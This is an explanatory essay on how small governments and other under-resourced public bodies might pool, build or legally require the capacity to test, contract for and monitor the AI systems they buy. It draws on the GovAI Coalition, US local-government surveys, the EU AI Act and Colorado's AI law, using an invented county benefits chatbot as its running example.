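# Can small governments and other under-resourced institutions pool the capacity to oversee AI?

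## What a small government must find out about an AI system, and how the work can be shared

Local governments in the United States buy most of the AI they use, and someone has to check it. Rural hospitals and small regulators have the same task. A large city can assign it to a data team or a privacy office, but most public bodies have neither. About three-quarters of American municipalities have fewer than 5,000 residents, according to Route Fifty's *While Washington talks AI, 16,000 small towns are on their own* (2026), a commentary by Alton Henley, a business dean at a Maryland college. Henley describes a clerk-treasurer in an Indiana town of 1,200 who runs payroll, utility billing and building permits, and is in practice also the town's technology officer.

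Such bodies might do the checking by pooling, in which several institutions share the cost, staff or results of work that each would otherwise do alone or not at all. People disagree about how far pooling can replace in-house expertise, meaning an institution's own staff who can judge an AI system and act on that judgment.

In a hypothetical county of 30,000 people, the three-person IT office spends its days on passwords, backups and the sheriff's radios. A vendor offers the county a website chatbot that answers residents' questions about benefits, such as who qualifies for food assistance, which papers to bring and how to appeal a refusal. A resident who gets a wrong answer may never apply or may miss the deadline to appeal.

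### Four tasks

General testing means finding out whether the chatbot does what the vendor says, on any suitable data. The county, or anyone else, could write a few hundred questions about the federal food-assistance rules, put them to the chatbot and mark the answers against the rulebook. This takes someone who can write a fair set of questions and interpret the score correctly. For example, suppose the chatbot answers all 200 questions correctly, and the questions are a fair sample of what residents ask. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%. If only 20 of the questions were in Spanish, the error rate for Spanish speakers could be as high as about 14%.

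Local testing means finding out whether the system works on the buyer's own records, residents and procedures. The invented county runs its own winter heating fund and moved its benefits office across town in March. A chatbot with a perfect score on the federal rules can still send people to the old building. *Procuring Public-Sector AI*, a guide for local governments by Eslami, Heidari and colleagues (2025), similarly notes that judging a chatbot for 311, the non-emergency city phone line, requires knowing which residents already have trouble getting through, for instance because of language. A caseworker with twenty years at the counter has more of this knowledge than a data scientist, though somebody still has to turn it into a test. The National Academies' *Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making* (2025) raises the question of whether the data behind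 the system are accurate, complete, up to date and representative of the people to whom they apply. To answer it, the county would need to go through the web pages and fee schedules from which the chatbot draws its answers.

Contract terms settle who pays if a resident sues over a wrong answer, whether the vendor may train its models on what residents type, whether it must give notice before it changes the software, and whether the county may see the logs. Negotiating these terms takes the skills of a lawyer or purchasing officer, plus enough knowledge of how AI fails to ask for the right clauses. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), by Johnson, Silva and colleagues, draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven cities. It describes one city that could not reach its vendor and then learned that its contract entitled it to five support calls. The cities also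 had to sign a contract before they could use any system behind a vendor's paywall. A buyer in that position can test the system only after committing to it, so the contract has to include the right to test and to cancel after a bad result.

Monitoring means checking the system after purchase, as the software, the data and its use change. Federal food-assistance income limits change every October. The vendor may replace the language model underneath the chatbot at any time, and residents may start asking it about evictions, a topic nobody tested. Much of the work is dull. Every month, someone who can recognise a wrong answer and has the authority to switch the chatbot off must read a sample of conversations. The work also never ends, which makes monitoring the hardest of the four for an office of three. The National Academies' list includes whether a government has the staff to manage a system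 after deployment, and who has the authority to decide about its performance. Eslami and colleagues say that continued monitoring, like interpreting what vendors report, takes specialised training.

### How AI gets in

All of this assumes that the county knows it is acquiring AI. Often it doesn't.

The textbook route is a competitive request for proposals. The county writes down what it needs, vendors respond, a panel scores the responses, the best few give demonstrations, and lawyers negotiate a contract with the winner. In one of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, ten employees scored every vendor from 1 to 15 on each criterion. The four tasks fit naturally into this process, because the county can put its questions in the request and its protections in the contract. It is also the slowest route, and a county with three IT staff does not have ten evaluators.

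Most governments let employees make purchases below a cost threshold at their own discretion, usually on a government purchasing card. The threshold varies from place to place. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that the thresholds exist to triage risk by dollar value. That approach suits office furniture better than AI, where price is a poor guide to risk. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. If the invented vendor charged $90 a month, a benefits supervisor could put the chatbot on a card, accept the vendor's standard terms with a click and never speak to the IT office.

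Free tools leave even less of a trace. An employee can open ChatGPT in a browser and paste in a resident's letter. Governments sometimes get larger systems for free too. The data company Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a philanthropic donation, which bypassed the usual purchasing checks.

AI also arrives in software that a government already owns. Eslami and colleagues warn that vendors may add AI features to a product after purchase without the buyer's knowledge. The company that supplies the county's case-management system could add a benefits chatbot in a routine update, leaving no purchase to review. Contractors may also use AI in their work for the county without mentioning it.

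The last route is piggybacking, which means buying under a contract that another government has already negotiated, so the county doesn't have to run its own competition. Johnson and colleagues found that cities buying this way often did not reopen the contract to add terms. If the county did the same, it would get only the AI protections the first buyer asked for, and a contract from 2021 may have none.

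Some cities have responded by separating the review of AI from its purchase. Tempe, Arizona, requires an IT review of every AI acquisition. In another city, employees tick a box in the purchasing software if a request involves AI, and the software sends the request to trained reviewers. Both approaches require people who can review AI systems.

### Ways of sharing the work

A shared service is one unit that performs a function for several governments, by contract or joint ownership. Five neighbouring counties might jointly hire two analysts to test chatbots, review contracts and read transcripts for all five.

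Under a cooperative contract, one public body runs the bidding and negotiates the terms, and others may buy from the contract without a new competition. This is a form of piggybacking that the lead buyer has planned for. The county would choose the chatbot from a list and accept its price and terms.

Technical assistance is advice, templates, training or expert staff that a higher level of government or a university gives to smaller bodies. The state might lend the county an engineer for a month, or a university might help it run a trial. The county still makes the decision and usually does most of the work.

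Shared templates are documents that someone writes once and each government fills in or adapts. The best-known American set comes from the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that the City of San José started in 2023. The set includes a model AI policy, an addendum for vendor contracts, and the AI FactSheet, a form on which vendors answer questions about their systems. States also provide templates, so this arrangement overlaps with technical assistance.

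A pooled evaluator tests or reviews a system once for many institutions that rely on the result. It could put those few hundred food-assistance questions to every benefits chatbot on the market and publish the scores. Peer networks are a looser arrangement in which institutions share their experience with tools. NYSAC's *New York Counties Collaborate on AI Dashboard* describes a site where county staff post their assessments of a tool's cost, security and ease of use for other counties to read. Jordan's (2026) *How NLC's AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI* describes a National League of Cities forum that meets quarterly to evaluate tools and uses. Sharing experience is cheaper than testing but gives a buyer less information about how often a system is wrong.

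The table sets out what each arrangement claims to cover, which may be more than it delivers.

| Arrangement | General testing | Local testing | Contract terms | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service | Yes | Yes, if its staff work with each member's records | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperative contract | In part: the lead buyer compares bids | No | Yes | Only what the vendor must report |
| Technical assistance | Sometimes | Helps the buyer do it | Advice | Training for it |
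| Shared templates | Vendors' own answers | No | Yes | Clauses that allow it |
| Pooled evaluator | Yes | No | No | Only if it retests new versions |

Contract terms are easy to share, and nearly every arrangement offers help with them. Few offer much help with local testing. Only a shared service claims to do the testing for the buyer, by employing people who get to know each member, which is close to having in-house experts shared among several employers.

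### How large the gap is

The most detailed recent figures for counties come from the New York State Association of Counties' *New York County AI and GenAI Productivity Survey* (2026), which surveyed 299 employees in 29 counties between December 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 63% used at least one generative AI tool, and 79% of the users used ChatGPT. Among users who gave feedback on productivity, 77% reported some improvement, and 23% said they saved three hours or more a week. Eighteen counties had an AI policy, but only a fraction had received training. The most worrying figures concern confidential data. Of all respondents, 63% handled it, and 57% of those used generative AI without clear guardrails, which is about 36% of everyone who answered.

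These results call for caution because 300 people across 29 counties is only about ten per county, and people who use AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. The contractor CAI, which also works on the association's dashboard, compiled the report with help from generative AI. The pattern is still believable, since a county can copy its neighbour's policy in an afternoon but can't copy training.

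Smaller places look similar, with fewer policies. *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) reports a survey of 35 officials, mostly from Pennsylvania townships and boroughs of 5,000 to 20,000 people. Two-thirds used generative AI at least monthly for work, more than a quarter used free personal accounts for it, and most had no policy on it. Half named lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to responsible use, ahead of budget at 38%. The sample was tiny and self-selected, as the paper acknowledges. WisBusiness' *Local government leaders report limited AI usage* (2026) describes a university survey answered by 92 of 579 city and village leaders in Wisconsin. About 49% used AI occasionally and 16% frequently, and few had policies or other structures to govern it. Places whose leaders used AI at least occasionally averaged 7,403 residents, against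 2,279 for the rest. About 13% of the users, or roughly ten places, had put up something public-facing, such as a chatbot. The invented county's chatbot is therefore unusual for now, but it may not meet much resistance. The Center for Policy Design and Governance at Syracuse University surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York, many from rural towns and villages, and found them moderately comfortable with AI that provides information but much less so with AI in democratic decision-making.

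National figures are older. The International City/County Management Association surveyed local governments in spring 2024 and got 635 responses, 41% of them from places of 5,000 to 24,999 people. In ICMA's *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* (2024), 9% of respondents had an organisation-wide AI policy or strategy, 10% had hired or appointed staff to guide AI use, and 4.5% had trained the whole organisation. These figures are now a baseline, although the first two are still quoted as current, as Jordan did in May 2026. There is hardly any national evidence on the smallest towns, because professional associations survey their members and most small towns don't belong. Henley thinks a proper study would cost about $200,000 and take nine months.

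### Three answers

One answer to this shortage is to pool the work. On this view, the invented county should never test a chatbot by itself, because hundreds of other counties are looking at the same product and one good test could serve them all. The county would only have to read the result and sign a contract that someone else negotiated. How well this works depends on how much of the checking is the same everywhere, and the heating fund and the office that moved in March are reasons to think some of it differs by county.

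Others think the county should build its own expertise. In their view, someone on staff has to know enough to read a test report, notice that it doesn't cover the heating fund, and tell the vendor no. They may welcome a pool as help for that employee, but they doubt it can replace the employee. They still have to explain how a county with three IT staff will pay for a fourth.

The remaining option is to shift the burden from buyers to vendors by law. A statute could require the chatbot's maker to test it, disclose the results, report failures and pay for the harm they cause, no matter which county buys it or how. That would cover purchases made on a card and features added in an update, which a buyer's own review tends to miss. But a regulator would need staff to enforce the statute, and many regulators are small institutions themselves.

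## The case for pooling

The City of San José has nearly a million residents and its own digital privacy team, so it is far better placed than most local governments to question a software company. Yet when its staff asked vendors in 2023 how their products used data and protected privacy, the vendors were reluctant to tell them. According to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*, a page on the city's website, staff in other governments had met the same reluctance, and San José proposed that they join forces. About 50 agencies came to the first meeting in November 2023, and the group became the GovAI Coalition.

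If San José couldn't get answers on its own, a county of 30,000 has little hope of getting any. Supporters of pooling argue that a test costs the same however many governments use the result, and that a group of buyers can insist on answers when a single buyer can't. They add that vendors would rather answer one set of questions than hundreds, and that members can learn from each other's failures.

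### One test, many users

Suppose a thorough evaluation of the benefits chatbot costs $60,000. Checking the chatbot against one county's heating fund, office addresses and residents costs another $3,000, or about 60 hours of a caseworker's time at $50 an hour. A county working alone pays $63,000. If 30 counties share the evaluation, each pays $2,000 towards it and $3,000 for its own check, for a total of $5,000, which is 92% less. These dollar figures are invented, but pooling saves money in the same way for any test that is expensive to run and cheap to share.

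In general, each of N members pays E/N + L, where E is the cost of the shared evaluation and L is the cost of the local check. Adding members reduces only E/N. The local check makes up 60% of each county's bill with 30 counties and 94% with 300, and no pool can bring the bill below $3,000, the cost of the local check.

This calculation holds only if all $60,000 of evaluation work is common to every county. If a third of it is specific to each county, because the evaluators need that county's web pages and fee schedules to mark many of the answers, each county has to pay for $20,000 of the work itself.

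| Counties sharing | Cost to each if the whole evaluation is common | Cost to each if a third of it is local |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $63,000 | $63,000 |
| 5 | $15,000 | $31,000 |
| 30 | $5,000 | $24,333 |
| 300 | $3,200 | $23,133 |

In the right-hand column, expanding the pool from 30 counties to 300 saves each member only $1,200. Past a few dozen members, the cost per member depends heavily on how much of the work is common to all of them and hardly at all on the size of the pool.

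Still, the comparison with $63,000 understates the value of pooling in one way. No county of 30,000 people would spend that much to test a chatbot that costs $90 a month, so its $5,000 buys a test that otherwise wouldn't happen. Tests also go out of date when vendors change their models. If the vendor releases three versions in a year and each needs the full check, a county working alone would pay $189,000 and a pool member $15,000. But running a pool costs money, and someone has to put up the first $60,000.

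The GovAI Coalition first applied this reasoning to documents. Its *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes hundreds of people together doing "the work that practitioners would normally do alone". In four months they wrote the model policy, contract addendum and AI FactSheet, a policy manual, an AI incident response plan and a template for describing AI projects. They also set up a registry where vendors could post their completed FactSheets. Working-group members put in hundreds of hours on top of their normal jobs.

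Documents suit pooling unusually well, because a county can adopt a model policy with a few edits and a vote. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, make the same cost argument for model contract clauses, which one working group could draft for dozens of jurisdictions. They also warn that any gaps in a shared contract affect every government that uses it. Even with shared documents, the buyer still has to do much of the work. Under the guide, a chief AI officer "or the equivalent staff" reads the vendor's FactSheet and decides whether the system meets the agency's needs. In the invented county, one of the three IT staff would have to do this on top of their other work.

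### Asking together

In *Cities Co-Creating the Future of AI* (2024), an interview published by the Bay Area planning nonprofit SPUR, Albert Gehami said that "no one agency is large enough" to influence where AI is going, but that agencies that state common expectations have leverage over the industry. Gehami is San José's privacy officer and one of the coalition's founders.

Polsky and Doty (2024), in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, give an example of what happens without it. An agency was comparing bids for translation software, and one vendor called its accuracy figure proprietary and refused to share it. The agency's task was to compare the systems' performance, and it could not do that without the figure. (Doty works on AI for San José.)

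Suppose that documenting the chatbot properly would cost its vendor $10,000 in staff time and legal review. One county paying $90 a month brings in $1,080 a year, so the vendor does better to lose the sale than to answer. Thirty counties bring in $32,400 a year, which makes answering worthwhile if they all insist. A shared form also lets the vendor answer once, for about $333 per customer, when thirty different questionnaires might cost several times the $10,000. Polsky and Doty expect vendors to welcome this, since technology companies don't want to build one product for Los Angeles and another for San Francisco. Kim and Kesari think clear common terms would help small vendors most, because they have no government-affairs staff to work out what each buyer wants.

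This argument depends on buyers being willing to walk away. If only ten of the thirty counties would refuse to buy, the vendor has $10,800 at stake against a cost of $10,000 and could decide either way. If only three would refuse, it can ignore them. In late 2024 SPUR put the coalition at more than 300 local governments, and Gehami said that over 100 agencies had adopted its materials or were doing so. But adopting a template is a much weaker commitment than turning down a product that a department wants.

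Sharma and Adler (2024), in *The Power of the Collective Purse*, make the fullest case for the coalition as a bargaining unit. They note that state and local governments spent about $1.3 trillion on procurement in 2019, against $586 billion for the federal government. Most of the state and local spending gives governments no leverage over AI companies, because the total covers everything they buy, including road repairs and school buses. Sharma and Adler also report, without figures, that members struggled to get FactSheets from vendors individually and did better as a group. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the coalition can match the power of large AI companies. Leverage probably varies by vendor. A firm that sells benefits software only to counties can't ignore thirty of them, but a firm that sells a general-purpose model worldwide probably can.

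The law may also limit this. In a public question session that the GovAI Coalition held around its launch in March 2024, someone from Portland said the city's procurement team thought vetting AI vendors this way could be illegal in Oregon, because of laws on transparency and fairness to vendors. The organisers replied that they had heard everything from "this is necessary" to "this cannot be done", and that the answer depended on what an agency asked for and how it got the information.

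### Learning from other people's mistakes

A county that watches only its own chatbot is likely to miss rare faults. Suppose the chatbots in 30 counties sometimes give residents the wrong deadline for an appeal, and each county has a 5% chance of noticing in a given year. A county working alone would take 20 years on average to notice. If the counties watch independently and share what they find, the chance that at least one notices within a year is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

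The coalition designed its registry partly for this purpose. The January 2024 meeting slides *Government AI Coalition* (Gehami, Doty and Jacquez, 2024) describe a view open only to agencies, where members would report which vendors' systems they had used and how it went. The template for AI projects has a similar purpose and includes pitfalls that other agencies should avoid.

Pooled data can also improve the tests. The test in the earlier example had only 20 questions in Spanish, so even a perfect score left room for an error rate of about 14%. If 30 counties each contributed 20 Spanish questions about the federal rules, the test would have 600, and a perfect score would lower that ceiling to about 0.5%. Members have begun to share such data. GovAI Coalition (2025) slides list nearly 27,000 pairs of translated phrases in 15 languages, contributed by nine agencies. According to Sharma and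 Adler, San José used city data to improve its own Vietnamese translation model by 5–10%.

Sharing reports of failures is harder than sharing phrases. Someone has to notice the wrong deadline, recognise that the software caused it, write it up and post it under the county's name, while the county is still the vendor's customer. Few offices have much reason to do this for strangers. The 79% figure is based on the assumption that every county that notices the fault also reports it.

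### Experts at the centre

The coalition works best for governments that can spare someone to attend its meetings. Other supporters of pooling want a central body that would go to the places that can't.

In *A Federal Center of Excellence to Expand State and Local Government Capacity*, a 2025 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kawakami, Holstein and Zhu argue that hiring new experts in each agency, or training every relevant employee, "is not cost- or resource-effective". They expect that without federal help, AI will concentrate in well-resourced agencies and leave poorer communities behind. They propose a "hub and spoke" model. The hub would be a small group of experts from government, universities and civil society, housed in the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. The spokes would be existing state and local employees.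 Each group of agencies would get an adviser to help with real purchases, in tasks such as drafting a contract, choosing between proposals or planning for maintenance. The centre would also run a platform where agencies could share problems and sample contracts, but it would have no power to approve or block purchases.

Kawakami and her colleagues borrow the model from hospital networks and from Microsoft, where a central team of responsible-AI experts trains people in the product and sales teams. Unlike the arrangement in the chatbot calculation, the hub shares teachers, and the county still has to judge the chatbot itself. So the proposal partly accepts the view that small governments need expertise of their own. That also makes it hard to scale. If the hub had 20 advisers and each worked with 40 agencies a year, it would take 20 years to reach the 16,000 small towns that Henley writes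 about. Much of the help would have to come from agencies advising one another.

British councils face similar problems. In *Time to reform the procurement of AI in local government*, Machirori writes as a senior researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. She finds that councils often duplicate each other's efforts and have little access to shared knowledge. On their own they "lack the power to reshape procurement frameworks", so they have to trust suppliers to hold themselves to public standards. She wants a national taskforce to collect evidence on AI pilots, study dominant suppliers, write contract templates with industry and regulators, coordinate training, and provide independent advisers for councils with fewer resources.

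Machirori and Gehami agree that a single council is too weak to bargain. Gehami expects many local governments acting together to have enough leverage, but Machirori thinks lasting change has to involve central government, which already has power over the conditions in which councils operate. If she is right, the coalition could save its members a lot of drafting and still fail to influence the largest vendors.

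### From 50 agencies to 900

The GovAI Coalition went public on March 13, 2024, when it published its first templates and an open letter. In a guide that month, it reported over 150 agencies and 400 people. Government Technology, a trade magazine that co-hosts the coalition's annual summit, reported 550 agencies and 1,700 members that December. The coalition's slides from August 2025 list over 850 agencies and 2,500 members. By April 2026 the figures were over 900 and 3,000, so growth in agencies had slowed sharply. The numbers can look inconsistent because some sources count people and others count governments. For example, Government Technology's page for the *GovAI Coalition Summit 2024* (2024) lists over 600 public servants from 250 governments.

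According to ICMA's podcast page *EP45 GovAI Coalition*, visiting members can sit in on any of the seven committees with no set time commitment. The membership figures are therefore a poor guide to how many governments do any of the work. But small governments have done some of it. Sharma and Adler report that Nederland, Colorado, with 1,500 residents, ran the group on uses of large language models, and that Lebanon, New Hampshire, with about 15,000, ran the group on adoption by small governments.

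On April 7, 2026, San José's city council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. According to San José Spotlight, a local news site, it did so because volunteers were doing the work and foundations that might have paid for staff didn't want to fund a body backed by a city government. Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit* reported that getting charitable status would take about nine months. Government officials will still fill the board, with no seats reserved for any one city. Macasero's *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* reported that board members will serve as individuals and that the new body plans to earn money from events, training and private sponsorship.

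The coalition has since become a project of the Hopewell Fund, a charity that handles money and administration for groups without charitable status. Industry Insider — California's *GovAI Coalition Looks to Fill New Top Leadership Spot* reported that the coalition was looking for its first executive director. The Packard Foundation's *Hopewell Fund* page lists grants of $118,000 for the move and $450,000 over three years for core support. The core grant comes to $150,000 a year, or about $167 for each member agency. That might pay for a director, but not for many $60,000 evaluations.

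San José will host the GovAI Coalition's summit on December 9 and 10, 2026, and members will discuss the coalition's future at a town hall the next day. The agenda in Government Technology's *GovAI Coalition Summit 2026* (2026) includes documents for buying generative AI cooperatively and a draft framework for governing AI agents.

### What the case predicts

If the supporters of pooling are right, small governments that share a function should pay less for it or get a service they lacked before. Jointly negotiated contracts should have lower prices or stronger protections than a small buyer gets alone. Vendors should answer a shared form more fully than they answered San José in 2023, and news of a failure in one county should reach the others in time for them to act. A system that passes a shared test should also work in counties that took no part in testing it. If local checks keep overturning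 the shared result, the table's right-hand column is the realistic one, and pooling saves much less.

The coalition's March 2024 guide set dated targets that offer an early test. It aimed for 100 agencies to adopt policies or practices based on its templates by March 2025, and judging by Gehami's figure, it seemed on course by November 2024. It wanted 45 written-up AI projects by March 2025 and had over 50 by August. It also wanted vendors to submit 200 FactSheets to the registry by March 2025, but the registry had a little over 50 that August. Vendors can give a FactSheet to a buyer without posting it, so the registry undercounts the forms in use. Members were roughly on schedule for the targets they could reach by their own work, but the registry fell about three-quarters short of the target that depended on vendors, while the coalition grew from 150 agencies to 850.

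## The case for in-house expertise and the case for binding vendors by law

People who think pooling falls short explain the GovAI Coalition's shortage of vendor FactSheets in two ways. Some blame the county's lack of expertise, because shared forms change little if nobody in the office can tell a good answer from an evasive one. Others think the coalition is relying on voluntary requests for information that the law should require vendors to provide. Both groups can agree that pooling helps, but they would spend additional money differently.

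### Expertise that a buyer can't borrow

Competition protects most buyers who don't understand what they are buying. Someone who knows nothing about engines can still stop using a taxi company whose cars break down. In *Sharing Power* (1993), the public administration scholar Donald Kettl argued that governments usually lack this protection. His cases included Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, and the Department of Energy's production of nuclear weapons. He found that the weaker the competition among suppliers, the harder they were to manage. Where competition is missing, a government has to be a "smart buyer" that knows what it wants and can judge what it has bought. Otherwise it risks losing its sovereignty to its suppliers.

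A benefits chatbot is very different from a nuclear weapons plant. If several firms sell one for $90 a month and the county can cancel at any time, competition gives the county some protection. Kettl's argument fits the county's case-management system better. Moving years of records to another vendor might take a year, so the county would probably keep the system even after a bad update. If the vendor then added a chatbot to it, the county's main protection would be an employee who could recognize wrong answers.

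Uninformed buyers do miss things. A city employee told Johnson and colleagues that when their team bought a chatbot service, the risk of wrong answers was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Larger governments make similar mistakes. Michigan's contract for MiDAS, its automated unemployment benefits system, let the state audit the vendor's data privacy and security. *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson 2023), a report for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, found that this right did not help the state catch more than 40,000 false findings of fraud. Privacy and security audits are not designed to find that kind of error.

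A pool could have told Michigan what to audit, but Michigan would still have needed someone able to use the advice. In a 1990 paper about companies, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called an organisation's ability to use outside knowledge its "absorptive capacity" and argued that it depends on what the organisation already knows. For example, a privacy specialist interviewed by Johnson and colleagues said her department asks vendors for their R-squared value, which measures how much of the variation in outcomes a model accounts for, but doesn't know whether the number is good.

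Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pooled test report reveals a serious fault in a chatbot 80% of the time. The employee who reads the report understands what it means for the county 30% of the time, and can stop the purchase half the time. The report then prevents 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 12% of bad purchases. A perfect report would raise that to 15%, while training the employee to understand the existing report 80% of the time would raise it to 32%. If employees already understood nearly every report, improving the report would be the better investment, but the staff of a three-person IT office may know very little at the start.

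A pool can't supply the authority to stop a purchase either. In one city, where every AI purchase needs a review, a vendor told the IT director that basic performance information was proprietary, and she turned the product down. In other cities, reviewers couldn't reject products, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor hadn't met the city's standards.

Johnson and colleagues, most of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University, conclude that government employees are best placed to do most of the work of governing AI because they can better represent the needs of residents and colleagues, for example when deciding what to measure. One department wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system still worked. The vendor neither shared evaluations nor explained how to do one, so the staff came up with their own measures. An official in another city valued such evaluations partly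 because they built the city's own expertise. If people learn to judge AI by testing it, a government that hands all its testing to a pool may never learn how to judge AI itself.

The study is weak evidence about a county of 30,000 because it drew mostly on larger cities and counted anything under 200,000 residents as small. The interviewees also disagreed about who should monitor and audit systems. Seven of the 19 thought vendors should do this for their own systems, while four had evaluated systems themselves.

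### Would a few trained people be enough?

Supporters of pooling can accept most of this and still think the county needs only a little expertise. Steven Kelman, who headed the White House's procurement policy office in the 1990s, shares Kettl's view that governments must be smart buyers. But he also points out in *Remaking Federal Procurement* that a buyer "need not know how to produce" what it buys. It needs to specify its requirements, choose a suitable contract, pick the right supplier, and manage the contract after signing.

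In the invented county, the caseworker with twenty years at the counter could do this work. If she took a week's course on reading test reports and then spent a day a month on transcripts and vendor notices, it would take 17 working days in the first year, or about 7% of her time.

A pool could make the privacy specialist's job easier by publishing an accuracy threshold, so that she wouldn't need to know what makes a good R-squared. Several officials told Johnson and colleagues that they wanted clear thresholds for acceptable accuracy, which existing reform efforts deliberately leave each city to set. Others wanted a third party to vet systems for them. *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall 2025) proposes writing shared performance benchmarks into cooperative contracts, so that a vendor that meets them can sell to many cities at once.

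Emily Royall led San Antonio's testing of new technology for seven years, and her experience shows both the value and the limits of in-house expertise. Her team ran nearly 30 pilots and found that classification software trained on closed campuses in distant Midwestern cities often failed in the field in San Antonio. A buyer without a testing team could easily have missed that. But when the team put its own requirements for responsible AI into large purchases, the city lacked the leverage to make them work. San Antonio met Kettl's definition of a smart buyer, since it knew what it wanted and could judge what it was offered, but it still couldn't get its terms.

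The plan for the caseworker is also fragile. If she has a 15% chance of leaving each year, she has a 44% chance of still being there after five years. A published threshold won't help her much with the heating fund either. Supporters of in-house expertise would say that the county has ended up with only one busy amateur, but that most such places now have no one.

### Putting the duty on the vendor

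Fergusson agrees with the advocates of in-house expertise that agencies lack the knowledge and resources to strike out contract terms that favour vendors. He proposes that legislatures or regulators make protective terms compulsory. These would cover the vendor's use of data, reporting on how the system works, human review of decisions, and the agency's ability to take over a system or leave it.

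In the earlier example, thirty counties could influence a vendor only if enough of them were willing to walk away. A legal requirement removes that choice, because a county may not sign without the clause. Its purchasing officer no longer has to persuade the vendor, or the department head who wants the chatbot. A vendor that refused to pay for documenting its product would lose all thirty counties and every other public sale in the state.

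In *Protecting Privacy Through Stronger Procurement Policy*, written for EPIC, Forbes (2026) argues that Maine should bind vendors by law because large technology companies can refuse what a small state's negotiators want. She proposes that Maine require a code of conduct in every technology contract that state or local officials sign. Vendors would have to prove on request that a tool works as promised and accept independent audits, and the government could end the contract after a breach. Maine already has a similar rule for clothing, footwear and textiles, which requires bidders for state contracts to sign an affidavit that they and their suppliers will follow a code on pay, health, labour and the environment.

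This would cover only what governments buy by contract, so it would not apply to an employee who pasted a resident's letter into a free chatbot. Several city staff told Johnson and colleagues they were frustrated at having to argue for basics, such as knowing how a vendor would use residents' data. They thought these should be minimum requirements for selling in the market at all, perhaps through consumer protection or federal privacy law.

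Royall compares AI with other risky goods, such as water treatment chemicals. A city that buys these chemicals relies on clear standards and on independent laboratories that test against them, so a three-person office does not have to negotiate the purity of its chlorine. She points out that AI has no such laboratories or certification, so a law would have to create them or do without.

### The European Union's high-risk rules

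The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including deciding who qualifies for public benefits. The vendor of such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must be appropriately accurate, and the vendor must state its accuracy in the instructions. Before selling the system, the vendor must complete a formal assessment showing that it meets these requirements, and after the sale it must monitor the system and report serious incidents. These duties apply wherever the vendor is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A European town buying a system to decide benefit eligibility would get an accuracy figure without having to negotiate for it.

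None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them. The new date is December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as one that decides benefits claims, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already on sale by the relevant date, and new copies of them, are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If public authorities are the intended users, this exemption ends on August 2, 2030. A town that bought an older system in 2029 could therefore have no protection under these rules until August 2030.

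According to the regulation's preamble, the change was made because technical standards were late and national governments were slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules. The change also means that organisations that use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff are AI-literate. They only have to take measures to support AI literacy.

Even when the rules apply, most vendors of stand-alone systems will assess themselves. Of these systems, only biometric ones, such as remote face recognition, may need an outside assessment.

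### Colorado's narrower law

In 2024, Colorado passed the first American law on the use of AI in important decisions about people, then replaced it before it took effect. A federal court blocked enforcement of the old law on April 27, 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed the replacement on May 14. The new law drops the old one's risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care (Davis Polk, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, 2026).

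The vendor's remaining duties are mostly to inform. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as public benefits, jobs, housing and credit. The vendor must tell each organisation that uses the system about its intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and the kinds of data used to train it. The vendor must also supply instructions for monitoring and human review, and give notice of updates that are likely to affect the results. That notice could be the most useful part of the law for an office that can't watch for unannounced changes. But the vendor doesn't have to test the system or reach any level of accuracy.

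The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must adopt detailed rules by then. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed drafts on August 11, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for October 26. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI may delay the start, and Davis Polk says the date depends on the attorney general finishing the rules in time.

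The exemptions are a bigger concern for small public bodies. The law exempts chatbots that only give information, as long as they aren't intended or marketed for use in decisions about people and a usage policy forbids that use. It also exempts fraud prevention, so it might not cover a system like Michigan's. Most of the law doesn't apply to hospitals or to the companies that handle patient data for them, except in employment decisions. The law requires vendors to give documentation to persons "doing business in Colorado" that deploy the technology, but it doesn't specify whether that includes counties.

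The invented county's chatbot would probably fall outside Colorado's law. It would probably also fall outside the EU's high-risk rules, because it explains benefits and doesn't decide who gets them. European law does require that people know they are talking to a machine, but a resident who misses an appeal because the chatbot gave the wrong deadline still loses the benefit.

### Someone still has to check

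The Colorado legislature gave the attorney general $46,190 for the first year, assuming the new law would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about 830 hours. If it took 40 hours to review one vendor's documents and question its customers, the office could check about 20 vendors a year. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's disclosure rules, and residents can't sue under them. Until 2030, a vendor that breaks the rules will usually get 60 days to fix the problem before the attorney general can go to court.

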